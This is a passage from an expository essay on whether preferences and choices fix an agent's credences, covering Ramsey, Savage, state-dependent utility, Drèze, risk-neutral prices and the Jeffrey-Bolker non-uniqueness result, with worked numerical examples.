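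The difference may be that the stick was a signal and not a tool. Gnawing it did not bring salt, just as the pigeon's pecking did not bring food. So the rats' behaviour changed with the value of the salt, as the desire criterion requires, but it could not have rested on a true belief that gnawing would bring salt. However, a cue's attraction doesn't always change with the value of what it signals. Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, found that whether rats lost interest in a lever that signalled food depended on where they had learned to dislike the food.

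## Do choices between gambles fix an agent's beliefs?

An experiment can show that a rat expects food from a lever, but not whether the rat is 60% or 90% sure. Decision theorists measure people's confidence by offering them bets. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defined credence by the terms on which a person would bet. Ada, the forager, has a credence of 0.8 that her mushroom is edible, and she is offered a ticket that pays $100 if it is. If she values the ticket at exactly $80, we could infer her credence from the price. But that assumes each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. A cautious person with the same credence might swap the ticket for $71. So we need to know Ada's utilities to find her credences, but it looks as if we need her credences to find her utilities.

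### Ramsey's coin

Ramsey found a way out of this circle in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). He didn't think we could measure a belief by how strong it feels, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs the method he proposed instead.

We begin by looking for a proposition that Ada doesn't care about in itself, which Ramsey called ethically neutral, and that she thinks exactly as likely to be true as false. Suppose she doesn't care how a coin lands and prefers $100 to nothing. She is also indifferent between getting $100 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and getting nothing for heads and $100 for tails. If *c* is her credence in heads, then

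*c* × u($100) + (1 − *c*) × u($0) = *c* × u($0) + (1 − *c*) × u($100),

which rearranges to (2*c* − 1) × (u($100) − u($0)) = 0. The second factor isn't zero, because she prefers $100 to nothing, so *c* must be 0.5. We have found one of her credences without knowing how much she wants the money.

We can now use the coin to measure her utilities. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0 and getting $100 a utility of 1. We ask her for the smallest guaranteed sum she would accept in place of a toss for $100 or nothing. That sum has a utility of 1/2, and we can use it as a prize in further tosses.

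| Ada tosses for | She would swap the toss for | Utility of that sum |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or nothing | $40 | 0.5 |
| $100 or $40 | $65 | 0.75 |
| $100 or $65 | $81 | 0.875 |
| $81 or $65 | $73 | 0.8125 |

Finally, we use these utilities to measure her credence about the mushroom. If a bet gives her X when a proposition is true and Y when it is false, and she would swap the bet for Z, her credence in the proposition is

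(u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

Ada prefers the mushroom ticket to $65, but prefers $73 to the ticket. Her credence that the mushroom is edible is therefore between 0.75 and 0.8125, and more tosses would narrow the range.

The method assumes that Ada chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. Ramsey thought this was only a useful approximation to how people behave. Bradley defends him by arguing that Ramsey was using expected utility theory to measure belief, not trying to prove the theory.

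A less obvious assumption is that $100 is worth the same to Ada whether or not the mushroom is edible. If she bets that it is edible and wins, she gets $100 in a world where it is edible. Ramsey assumed that for every level of value there is a possible world at that level in which the mushroom is edible, and another in which it is deadly. Bradley argues that this is inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. He assumes instead that however good or bad a possibility is on average, some further circumstance would make it exactly as good as any other possibility we choose. Perhaps a large enough prize would make up for the mushroom's being deadly. Ada might be able to tell us how large, but she couldn't show us by choosing between bets on the mushroom, because those bets don't let her choose whether it is deadly.

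### Savage's theorem

Savage combined Ramsey's and de Finetti's work on bets with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had derived utilities from preferences between lotteries with known chances. He found credences before utilities, reversing Ramsey's order. If Ada would rather bet on the mushroom being edible than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, she thinks the mushroom is more likely to be edible than the coin is to land heads.

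Suppose she regards all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses as equally likely. We list some of them and ask whether she would rather win the prize if the mushroom is edible or if the result is on our list. If her credence that the mushroom is edible is 0.8, she will choose the mushroom when the list has 819 results and the list when it has 820. From those two choices, we can infer that her credence is between 0.7998 and 0.8008. We don't need to measure any utilities, as long as she wants the prize.

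Savage's axioms say when this procedure works. Apart from requiring that an agent rank all acts without going round in circles, four of them do most of the work:

- The sure-thing principle (P2) is Savage's version of Independence, so a state in which two acts have the same result doesn't affect which of them the agent prefers.
- P3 says that she ranks outcomes in the same order in every state she thinks possible. Someone who prefers an umbrella to an ice cream in the rain, but an ice cream to an umbrella in the sun, violates this axiom.
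- P4 says that which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. If Ada prefers to bet on the mushroom when the prize is $10, she must also prefer to when it is a bicycle.
- P6 says, roughly, that she can divide the possibilities as finely as we like, as we did by tossing the coin ten times.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all the axioms, she ranks acts by their expected utility. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) explains that the agent's utility function is then unique except for its zero and unit, and that only one probability function fits her preferences given that utility function. This uniqueness depends on assuming that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Karni points out that the axioms don't imply this assumption. It is a convention about how to describe the agent, and no choice she makes could refute it.

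### One set of choices, many credences

P3 seems to require that utility doesn't depend on the state, but it only requires the same *order* in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that a credence function *p* and a utility function *u* fit an agent's preferences. Take any other probability function *p′* that is positive wherever *p* is, and define a state-dependent utility function by

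*v*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*) × *p*(*s*)/*p′*(*s*).

When we multiply *v*(*x*, *s*) by *p′*(*s*), the *p′*(*s*) cancels and leaves *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*), which is what that state contributed originally. Every act therefore keeps the same expected utility.

Suppose a forager named Cora has a credence of 0.99 that the mushroom is edible. She will choose as Ada does if her utilities are Ada's multiplied by 0.8/0.99 (about 0.81) where the mushroom is edible and by 0.2/0.01 (20) where it is deadly.

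| Cora | Edible (credence 0.99) | Deadly (credence 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | good meal (+0.81) | death (−2,000) |
| Abstain | hunger (−0.81) | hunger (−20) |

Eating is worth 0.8 − 20 = −19.2 to her, and abstaining is worth −0.8 − 0.2 = −1, as for Ada.

A bet with a small prize was supposed to tell such people apart. Suppose a prize is worth 1 to Ada, so that a bet that wins it if the mushroom is edible is worth 0.8 to her, and a bet that wins it if the mushroom is deadly is worth 0.2. Cora is much surer that the mushroom is edible, but the prize is worth only about 0.81 to her if it is edible and 20 if it is deadly. The two bets are therefore worth the same to her as to Ada, since 0.99 × 0.81 ≈ 0.8 and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Cora satisfies P3 because multiplying all her utilities in a state by a positive number doesn't change their order, and she satisfies P4 because her preferences between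 bets are the same as Ada's whatever the prize.

It is hard to see why a prize should be worth about 25 times as much to Cora if a mushroom she hasn't eaten is deadly. Lewis would probably say that charity rules her out, even though she and Ada make the same choices.

New evidence doesn't help us distinguish Cora from Ada either. We could use the mark on the cap to distinguish Bea from Ada because Bea's utilities matched Ada's only in the totals for eating and abstaining, but Cora matches Ada in every state. Suppose Ada and Cora agree on the probability *l*(*s*) of the evidence in each state. Before we divide by the overall probability of the evidence, each state contributes *p′*(*s*) × *l*(*s*) × *v*(*x*, *s*) to Cora's score for an act, which equals Ada's contribution, *p*(*s*) × *l*(*s*) × *u*(*x*). The divisor differs between the two women but is the same for all of one woman's acts,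 so it can't change her ranking.

The mark is on 88% of edible mushrooms and 8% of deadly ones, so Ada's overall probability for it was 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.72, and Cora's was 0.99 × 0.88 + 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.872. When they see it, Ada's scores are −1.24 for eating and −1 for abstaining, as before. Cora's scores are Ada's multiplied by 0.72/0.872, or about −1.03 and −0.83, so she also abstains, even though she is now more than 99.9% sure that the mushroom is edible. However many marks they find, they will keep making the same choices as each other.

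### The husband and the hanged man

*Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) describes a more natural case of state-dependent utility than Cora's. A man loves his wife, who is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin landing heads. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, even if he thinks it no more likely than heads, because he could hardly enjoy the money if she died.

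Suppose a man thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, and $100 is worth 1 to him if she lives and 0.2 if she dies. A $100 bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, while the same bet on a fair coin is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.3, and a bet on her death is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. He values the bet on her survival five times as much as the bet on her death, so if we assume that money is worth the same to him either way, we will mistake the effect of his grief for optimism and conclude that his credence in her survival is 5/6. The loss of his wife doesn't itself affect this calculation, since it lowers his utility by the same amount whichever bet he makes.

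Savage replied later that month. He took the difficulty seriously, but proposed treating a consequence as a state of the person, so that the husband gets a life in a certain condition rather than $100. To measure the husband's credences, we then have to consider acts that would give him the same condition in every state of the world. Savage was prepared to imagine that the wife dies in the medical sense and yet returns to her husband in good health. He admitted that this might sound grotesque, but said he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation.

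This would solve the problem if the husband could bet with such prizes. But nobody can offer them to him, so we would have to ask him to imagine what he would choose. (Jeffrey's theory avoids these impossible combinations, but preferences in it fix probabilities less firmly.)

We could instead look for a prize whose value doesn't depend on the state. An example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), which Baccelli simplifies, shows why we can't identify that prize from choices alone. Suppose that tomorrow a pound will buy either one dollar or two. A trader is indifferent between getting $100 if it buys one and getting $100 if it buys two. If dollars are worth the same to her in both states, her credence in each is 1/2. But £100 will be worth $100 if the pound buys one dollar and $200 if it buys two, so she is also indifferent between getting £200 if it buys one and getting £100 if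 it buys two. If *pounds* are worth the same to her in both states, her credence is 1/3 that the pound will buy one dollar and 2/3 that it will buy two.

The trader has made no mistake, and her choices in one currency follow from her choices in the other. We might prefer the currency in which food prices are stable, since she presumably wants money for what it buys. That is a reasonable guess about her desires. Even if we made food the prize, we would still have to assume that she will be equally hungry in both states.

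### Asking what someone would choose

One remedy is to accept answers about hypothetical choices, as Savage in effect did. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, describe a football fan deciding whether to watch a game in an open stadium or on television. He can say in advance what he would do after different weather forecasts. For instance, he might plan to go to the stadium only if the forecast gives less than a 10% chance of rain.

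If the chance of rain is exactly 10%, the two options are equally good for him. The stadium is then better in nine cases out of ten and worse in one, so the harm from rain must be nine times the benefit of being there in good weather. Now that we know how his utilities compare, if he sets off for the stadium without hearing a forecast, we can infer that his own credence in rain is below 10%.

The same method works for the husband in Aumann's example. If he says that the bets on his wife's survival and death would be equally good if her chance of survival were one in six, then money must be worth five times as much to him if she lives as if she dies. His actual bets favour her survival by five to one. That difference in value accounts for the whole ratio, so his credence that she will survive is one half.

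Karni and Schmeidler's theory also requires the fan to be able to rank pairs such as being in the stadium in the rain and being at home in sunshine, and a consistency axiom links these rankings to his ordinary choices. They admit that it is hard to imagine a real situation in which he could choose between the two, but they think the comparison makes sense. They were replying partly to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had claimed in 1974 that observations could never uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when utility depends on the state.

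But they haven't quite shown that Arrow was wrong, because the fan's answer about a forecast he hasn't heard is a statement rather than a choice. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, likewise concludes that a full solution requires preferences that go beyond an agent's choices. And if we trust what the husband says about imaginary bets, it isn't clear why we shouldn't just ask him how likely he thinks his wife is to survive.

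### Influencing the outcome

Drèze's solution uses only choices, but it requires that the agent can influence which state occurs. Economists call such influence moral hazard, a term from insurance, where insured people may take less care to avoid a loss.

Suppose Ada can pick her mushroom in either of two woods with equal effort. Her credence that it will be edible is 0.8 for the north wood and 0.9 for the south wood. She will go south if we offer her a prize for bringing back an edible mushroom, and north if the prize is for a deadly one. We could discover that she has this influence over the outcome without following her. If we toss a coin to decide which bet she gets, she will want to know the result before she sets out, because her chance of winning is then (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, instead of 0.5 if she has to choose a wood first. Karni explains that Drèze used this kind of preference for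 early news as a sign that people believe they can affect what happens.

Now try to describe her as Cora again. For the north wood, we have to multiply Ada's credence in "edible" by 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24, and her credence in "deadly" by 0.01/0.2, or 0.05. If Cora's utilities are to stay the same whichever wood she visits, we have to use the same multipliers for the south wood. But 0.9 × 1.24 is about 1.11, and a credence can't be more than 1. If the multipliers are *a* and *b*, her credences must add up to 1 in both woods:

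0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 1 and 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 1.

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, which leaves only Ada. Baccelli proves that this works in general if the agent's influence gives her as many sets of credences as there are states, and none of them is a weighted combination of the others. He has to assume that using her influence doesn't lower her utility, or lowers it by the same amount however she uses it, and that her utilities don't depend on the act and the state together. If they did, we could choose new multipliers for each act and the problem would return.

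The obvious problem is that people have beliefs about many things they can't influence. Ada can choose where to pick a mushroom, but she can't affect whether the one already in her hand is deadly, or whether it rained last night. Dreze and Rustichini agree that choices don't identify an agent's credences about things she can't influence, and they suggest using hypothetical preferences instead.

When an agent can influence the outcome, a wrong description of her can also matter in practice. Karni mentions work on insurance in which two descriptions of a customer fit her original choices equally well but predict different choices after new information. An insurer who relies on the wrong description may revise the customer's policy in a way that she accepts but that gives her too little reason to take care. So the proof that Ada and Cora respond alike to evidence assumes that neither can affect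 the mushroom.

Karni's own remedy adds more kinds of choice. In one of his examples, a man gets a blood test for cholesterol, then chooses a regimen of diet and exercise and an insurance policy that pays out according to his later health. Karni considers the man's preferences among complete plans, which specify a regimen and a policy for each possible test result. Some policies may compensate him so fully for illness that he would be equally well off sick or healthy. Under such a policy, he has no reason to diet for the sake of his health, so he will compare regimens only by how unpleasant they are, whatever the test result. By looking for this pattern in his choices, we can find out which payments would leave him equally well off in either state of health. We can then use these payments as the standard prize we lacked for Aumann's husband.

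This depends on such policies existing. Insurance can make up for a damaged car, but Karni and Schmeidler had already pointed out that some insured things, such as life, health and heirlooms, are irreplaceable. There may be no payment that would leave the husband as well off without his wife as with her. Karni's axioms also require that, in a given state of health, how strongly someone prefers one payment to another doesn't depend on the regimen he has followed or the test result he has seen.

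### Agents who break Savage's rules

Baccelli concludes from the case of the two woods that Ada's credences were fixed because she used different ones for different bets, and that people can do this without influencing anything. Suppose a cautious forager has no single credence that the mushroom is edible, but thinks anything from 0.8 to 0.9 is reasonable, and judges each bet by the worst case. She values a prize for "edible" as if her credence in it were 0.8, and a prize for "deadly" as if her credence in "edible" were 0.9. These are the same two sets of credences Ada had for the two woods, and the same equations rule out any other multipliers.

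So choices can sometimes reveal more about the beliefs of someone who violates expected utility theory than about those of someone who follows it. Baccelli doesn't think this helps economists much if they want to infer beliefs from choices. The problem remains unsolved for agents who maximise expected utility and can't influence the state. The range from 0.8 to 0.9 also may not be purely a belief. The forager might be unsure how common deadly mushrooms are, or she might dislike uncertainty, in which case the unique number we have found is partly a desire.

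There are also more rival descriptions than Cora's example suggests. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) argues that even ordinary expected utility preferences have infinitely many representations in which utilities depend on the state, and infinitely many more in which credences depend on the act. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that some of these representations describe different minds even though they determine the same preferences.

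### Prices that combine belief and value

People in finance often don't need to separate investors' beliefs from their desires. Suppose investors think there is a 0.2 chance of a recession next year, and that a dollar will be worth twice as much to them if it comes, because they will be poorer. A contract that pays $1 in a recession then has a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and one that pays $1 otherwise has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 1/3 and 2/3. Economists call these numbers risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who didn't mind risk and held them as credences would value the contracts in the same way.

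In general, if *m*(*s*) is how much an extra dollar is worth in state *s*, the risk-neutral probability is

π(*s*) = *p*(*s*) × *m*(*s*) / Σ *p*(*t*) × *m*(*t*),

where the sum runs over all the states *t*. Ignoring interest, insurance that pays $90 in a recession will cost $30, although investors expect it to pay out only $18 on average. A trader who sees this price can work out that a new contract paying $60 in a recession and $30 otherwise should cost 60/3 + 30 × 2/3 = $40. She doesn't need to know how much of the price of the insurance came from fear that a recession was likely and how much from fear of being poor in one.

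The decision theorist Robert Nau builds a theory of rational choice on these numbers, which he treats as betting rates for money rather than as an agent's "true" credences. They also respond correctly to evidence. Suppose a report comes out that is twice as likely if a recession is coming as if one is not. It doubles the investors' odds of a recession, from 1:4 to 1:2, and also doubles the risk-neutral odds, from 1:2 to 1:1, so the trader can apply Bayes' rule directly to the market's numbers. Nau's condition is that, once it is settled whether there will be a recession, the investors have no further interest in what the report contains and no influence over it. A report that also made them poorer would violate this condition, because it would change what a dollar was worth to them.

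Risk-neutral probabilities can also change when nobody has learned anything about recessions. If the investors buy enough insurance to make a dollar worth the same to them whether or not a recession occurs, the risk-neutral probability of a recession falls from 1/3 to 0.2. The trader should change her prices, but a government deciding how many unemployment offices to open should not conclude that a recession has become less likely.

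## Can probability and utility be traded for each other without changing any preference?

Richard Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), doesn't separate states from outcomes, so it doesn't need Savage's assumption that each outcome is worth the same in every state. But in Jeffrey's theory an agent's credences can change somewhat without changing her preferences, as long as her utilities change to match, and Bolker proved exactly how much.

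### Ranking possible news

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent assigns each proposition a credence and a desirability. The desirability is the expected utility of the proposition's being true, which we can think of as how welcome the news would be. Suppose Dora is waiting to hear where her employer will send her. She thinks the coast, the hills, the city and the desert are equally likely, and their desirabilities for her are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The news that she is going to the coast or the city would have a desirability of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the same as the news that she is going to the hills.

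In general, if X and Y can't both be true,

des(X or Y) = [P(X) × des(X) + P(Y) × des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

So "X or Y" can't be better news than the better of the two or worse news than the worse.

The desirability of the coast is an average over the different things that might happen to her there. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates this with Savage's example of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks these are. Bolker's version of the theory assumes that we can divide every proposition further in this way, so desirability depends on belief at every level. Broome grants that the desirability of a complete possible world might not depend on belief, but Bolker's propositions are never that specific.

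Jeffrey's agents also don't have to rank gambles that they think impossible. Savage's theory lets an act attach any outcome to any state. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which defends Jeffrey's approach, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The paper explains that Jeffrey's agents instead rank only propositions they consider possible, including propositions about their own actions.

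The action that would be the best news isn't always the best one to take. In an example Broome takes from David Lewis, you and your twin each choose whether to act nicely or nastily. You both get 5 if you both act nicely and 1 if you both act nastily. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You do better by acting nastily, whatever your twin does. But she thinks as you do, so learning that you will act nicely would be good news, because it suggests that she will too. Broome accepts that this may be a serious objection to Jeffrey's theory as a guide to decisions, but not as an account of what it would be good to learn. So Dora's preferences may be judgements about news, in which case we couldn't discover them just by watching what she chooses.

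We can still learn something about her beliefs from these judgements. Suppose she will leave on Monday or Tuesday and doesn't care which. We ask whether she would rather hear "the coast on Monday, or the desert" or "the coast on Tuesday, or the desert". If she prefers the Monday version, she must think the coast on Monday is more likely than the coast on Tuesday, because that possibility does more to outweigh the chance of the desert. If she is indifferent, she must think them equally likely. Bolker's impartiality axiom requires this test for equal likelihood to give the same result if we replace the desert with anything else that isn't exactly as good as the coast. Broome finds this unsatisfactory because explaining the axiom requires assuming that she averages by credence, which the axiom is supposed to help prove. He adds that Savage's P4 has the same weakness.

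### Bolker's formula

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gives a theorem about when suitable credences and desirabilities exist and another about how far preferences determine them. If P and des fit an agent's preferences, so do

P′(X) = P(X) × (c × des(X) + d) and

des′(X) = (a × des(X) + b) / (c × des(X) + d),

provided that the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* meet three conditions:

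- *ad* − *bc* is positive, which keeps the propositions in the same order.
- c × des(X) + d is positive for every proposition X, which keeps every credence positive.
- c × des(T) + d = 1, where T is a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't", which makes the credences add up to 1.

Bolker proved that no other pairs fit. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) mention in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested this structure to Jeffrey.

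We can see why the formula works by defining a proposition's value as its credence times its desirability. P′ is then *c* times the old value plus *d* times the old credence, and the new value is *a* times the old value plus *b* times the old credence. Credences and values both add up when we join incompatible propositions, so these mixtures of them do too, and the new desirabilities obey the averaging rule. If *c* is 0, the credences stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability can change. If *c* is not 0, the new credences depend on the old desirabilities as well as the old credences.

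Dora's four postings have an average desirability of 0. If we take *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 1, we get the credences and desirabilities of a colleague, Flora.

| Posting | Dora's credence | Dora's desirability | Flora's credence | Flora's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.25 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.875 |
| Hills | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.833 |
| City | 0.25 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.25 |
| Desert | 0.25 | −3 | 0.1 | −7.5 |

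Flora is much more confident of a good posting, but she dreads the desert more. For her, "the coast or the city" is worth (0.4 × 1.875 − 0.2 × 1.25)/0.6 = 0.833, so she too finds it as welcome as the hills. The two women also rank less specific news the same way.

| News | Desirability for Dora | Desirability for Flora |
|---|---|---|
| Coast or hills | 2 | 1.43 |
| Coast or city | 1 | 0.83 |
| Coast, hills or desert | 0.33 | 0.31 |
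| Coast or desert | 0 | 0 |
| Hills or desert | −1 | −1.25 |
| City or desert | −2 | −3.33 |

The postings have the same values for both women (0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75). Ada and Cora, the foragers who always chose alike, also had matching values, and only these products of probability and utility mattered for them because each of their acts covered every state. But Dora's ranking also depends on her credences, because she divides the value of a piece of news by her credence in it to find how welcome it is. Once we fix the zero and unit of her desirabilities, we can vary only *c*.

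Even so, *c* can be anything between −1/3 and 1/3 for Dora, so her credence in the coast can be anything between 0 and 0.5. With *c* = −0.2, we get a pessimist with credences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, who ranks all the news just as Flora does. So we can't even tell from the ranking whether someone thinks the coast or the desert is more likely.

Samet and Schmeidler find a similar pattern in a model that keeps Savage's outcomes. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal and hopes that one editor will handle it rather than another. They show that all the credences that fit her preferences lie along a line from less to more optimistic. The more optimistic she is, the more "content" her utilities must be, meaning that a step from one good outcome to a better one is worth relatively little to her. For Dora, each step up from the desert to the coast is worth 2. For Flora, the step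 from the desert to the city is worth 6.25, but the step from the hills to the coast is worth only about 1.04. Some credences are the same in every description. For example, if Eve cares only about the journal's decision, the probability that a particular editor handled the paper, given that the journal accepted it, is fixed.

Dora's four postings only illustrate Bolker's theorem, which applies to propositions that we can divide without end. With just four cases, other descriptions can also fit her preferences. For example, credences of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, with desirabilities of 3, 1.5, −1.5 and −3, give Dora's ranking of all 15 possible pieces of news, although they don't come from the formula. We can rule out this description by also considering the day she leaves, if she thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely wherever she is going. Dora finds "the coast on Monday, or the city" exactly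 as welcome as "the coast, the hills or the desert", and so does Flora, but the rival description gives the two pieces of news desirabilities of 0.75 and 0.3.

### When desirability has no limits

Preferences determine credences if there is no limit to how good or how bad possible news can be. We could use *c* = 0.2 for Flora only because nothing was as bad as −5 for Dora. If one of the postings had been worth −6 to Dora, and the average had still been 0, c × des(X) + d would have been −0.2 and Flora would have had a negative credence. A smaller positive *c* would allow −6 but would still give a negative credence to something bad enough, and a negative *c* would give one to something good enough. So *c* must be 0, which makes *d* equal to 1 and P′ the same as P.

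Most decision theories can't allow unlimited utilities, because a gamble whose prizes grow in utility as fast as their chances shrink would then have infinite expected utility. Broome explains that Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't let us attach whatever chances we like to prizes. But he notes that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey gives an intuitive account of which preferences are unlimited in both directions. An agent with such preferences can't have a best or a worst proposition, but some agents with limited desirabilities don't either. A scale that is unlimited in only one direction doesn't show that an agent wants anything unusually strongly, because another choice of *c* can turn it into a limited one. So it is hard to say what in Dora's preferences would show whether they determine her credences.

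### Two measures and a rotation

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov, whose result Wei Dai mentioned, gave a version that makes probability and utility look more alike. He shifts and rescales the utilities so that they are all positive and average 1. If we add 4 to Dora's desirabilities and divide by 4, they become 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying each by her credence of 0.25 gives 0.4375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.0625. These numbers are positive and sum to 1, so they form a second probability function, Q. On the new scale, the expected utility of any event A is Q(A)/P(A).

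As Wei Dai noted, an agent with two such functions has to update both on new evidence, so we can't identify Dora's beliefs as whichever function obeys Bayes' rule.

Nesov then mixes the two functions:

p′ = αp + (1 − β)q and q′ = βq + (1 − α)p.

Nesov gives the condition for preserving preferences as α > β, but for this formula it should be α + β > 1. With *r* = q/p, the new ratio is (βr + 1 − α)/((1 − β)r + α). By Bolker's first condition, this keeps events in the same order when αβ − (1 − α)(1 − β), which simplifies to α + β − 1, is positive. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, for example, α is greater than β, but the coast's ratio is 0.69 and the desert's is 1.17, which reverses Dora's preference. With both at 0.8, the ratios are 1.39 for the coast and 0.47 for the desert, so the order stays the same although α isn't greater than β. His condition would be right for a slightly different mixture,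 p′ = αp + (1 − α)q and q′ = βp + (1 − β)q.

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, later described a geometric version by Scott Garrabrant. We draw each event as an arrow whose horizontal component is the event's probability and whose vertical component is that probability times the event's expected utility. We join two incompatible events by placing their arrows end to end. The steeper an arrow points upwards, the better the event. If we turn all the arrows by the same angle, they stay in order of steepness as long as none turns past the vertical, where its probability would become negative. The change from Dora to Flora also keeps the arrows in order, but it moves their tips sideways instead of turning them. Bolker's later account of his proof, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, also uses a two-dimensional space. Bolker explains that the probabilities are unique when only one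 direction in that space corresponds to a function that is never negative.

In Demski's example, you can take a left or a right path, and there are two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth +1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village, worth +0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. You don't yet know which path you will take, and you think your path is independent of which world you are in. The left path is worth 0.25 on average and the right path −0.25.

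If we turn the arrows anticlockwise by 30°, the left path is worth about 0.97 and the right path 0.29, so you still go left. But your credence in Left World is now 0.25 if you go left and 0.69 if you go right. On this description, you think your choice of path is evidence about which world you are in, although on the original description you didn't. Demski agreed that this was peculiar, but argued that it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. So descriptions that fit the same preferences can differ on what is evidence for what, as well as on how likely things are.

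A commenter objected that nothing here justifies the name "probability". If we write a ranking as a ratio of two quantities and call the denominator "probability", we should expect to be able to change both quantities together and keep the ranking. We do seem to need something besides the ranking to determine which quantity represents belief. Demski could reply that the denominator must be positive and add up over incompatible events, as probabilities do, but Nesov's Q meets these requirements too. Another commenter preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who began with consistency conditions on beliefs and only later brought in utility.

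### Adding to the ranking

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent thinks they are. If Dora ranks the coast and the desert as equally likely, then 1 + 3*c* must equal 1 − 3*c*, so *c* is 0 and we have her original credences. Joyce's theorem uses rankings made under suppositions, such as "if I took the left path". If both rankings satisfy his axioms, they fit only one probability function, and the utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

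Someone who hoped to derive beliefs from preferences will think that Joyce's answer gives up the project. Joyce thinks the project was a mistake because it tries to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire. He argues that this reduction leads to an unacceptable kind of pragmatism and forces theorists to make implausibly strong assumptions about preferences. But by answering this way, he also concedes that news rankings like Dora's don't determine beliefs by themselves.

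The second ranking doesn't have to determine the probabilities by itself. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* proves a related theorem and argues that, under certain conditions, the resulting probabilities carry more information than the agent's judgements of likelihood. Flora's case suggests how this is possible. Suppose all she says about likelihood is that the coast is exactly as likely as "the hills or the desert". Many sets of credences fit this statement, including 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.25. But if we also know her preferences, 1 + 3*c* must equal (1 + *c*) + (1 − 3*c*). So *c* is 0.2, and her credences must be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

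Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, keeps to a single ranking but includes conditionals in it, such as "if it rains tomorrow, we'll cancel the trip". If we set the desirability of a tautology at 0, his rule for a conditional is

V(if X, then Y) = P(X) × [V(X and Y) − V(X)].

Suppose the coast with a sea view is worth 5 to Dora, and the coast in general is worth 3. "If I go to the coast, I'll have a sea view" is then worth 0.25 × (5 − 3) = 0.5 to her, so she prefers it to "the coast, the hills or the desert", which is worth 0.33. By Bolker's formula, the coast with a sea view is worth 5/2 = 2.5 to Flora, so the conditional is worth 0.4 × (2.5 − 1.875) = 0.25 to her. She has the opposite preference, because "the coast, the hills or the desert" is worth 0.31 to her. The two women agreed about all the factual news, but they disagree about a conditional because its desirability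 depends directly on how likely they think the coast is.

Under Bradley's axioms, preferences determine a unique probability function, and desirabilities that are unique except for their unit. He also treats Savage's acts as conditionals, of the form "if this state holds, that outcome follows", and does not assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. However, he again relies on the assumption he used to repair Ramsey's method, which he admits is strong. It says that some further circumstance could always make up for the difference between two prospects. Joyce had rejected a similar assumption in a theory by Peter Fishburn. That assumption would require some circumstance that could make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Bradley replies that his assumption makes the result easier to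 prove but does not determine what the result is.

Preferences for conditionals are also hard to interpret. Bradley holds that an agent's credence in "if X, then Y" should be her credence in Y given X. Lewis and others proved that this leads to contradictions if conditionals obey the same logic as ordinary propositions and have ordinary probabilities, so Bradley gives conditionals a different logic. He adds that people's choices reveal their attitudes to conditionals only indirectly.

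Samet and Schmeidler return to Savage's idea of comparing different acts, but apply it to news. Suppose Dora's employer may toss a fair coin to choose her posting. If heads means the coast and tails means the desert, we can describe her as Flora only by giving her a credence of 0.8 in heads. If heads means the hills and tails means the city, that credence has to be 0.6. Each description works by itself, but together they imply that the coin is more likely to land heads when more depends on it. Samet and Schmeidler prove that if an agent's rankings for a large enough set of acts are consistent with each other in certain ways, exactly one pair of probability and utility functions represents them all. But Dora now has to rank news under acts that she may think impossible, which brings back a requirement that Jeffrey wanted to avoid.

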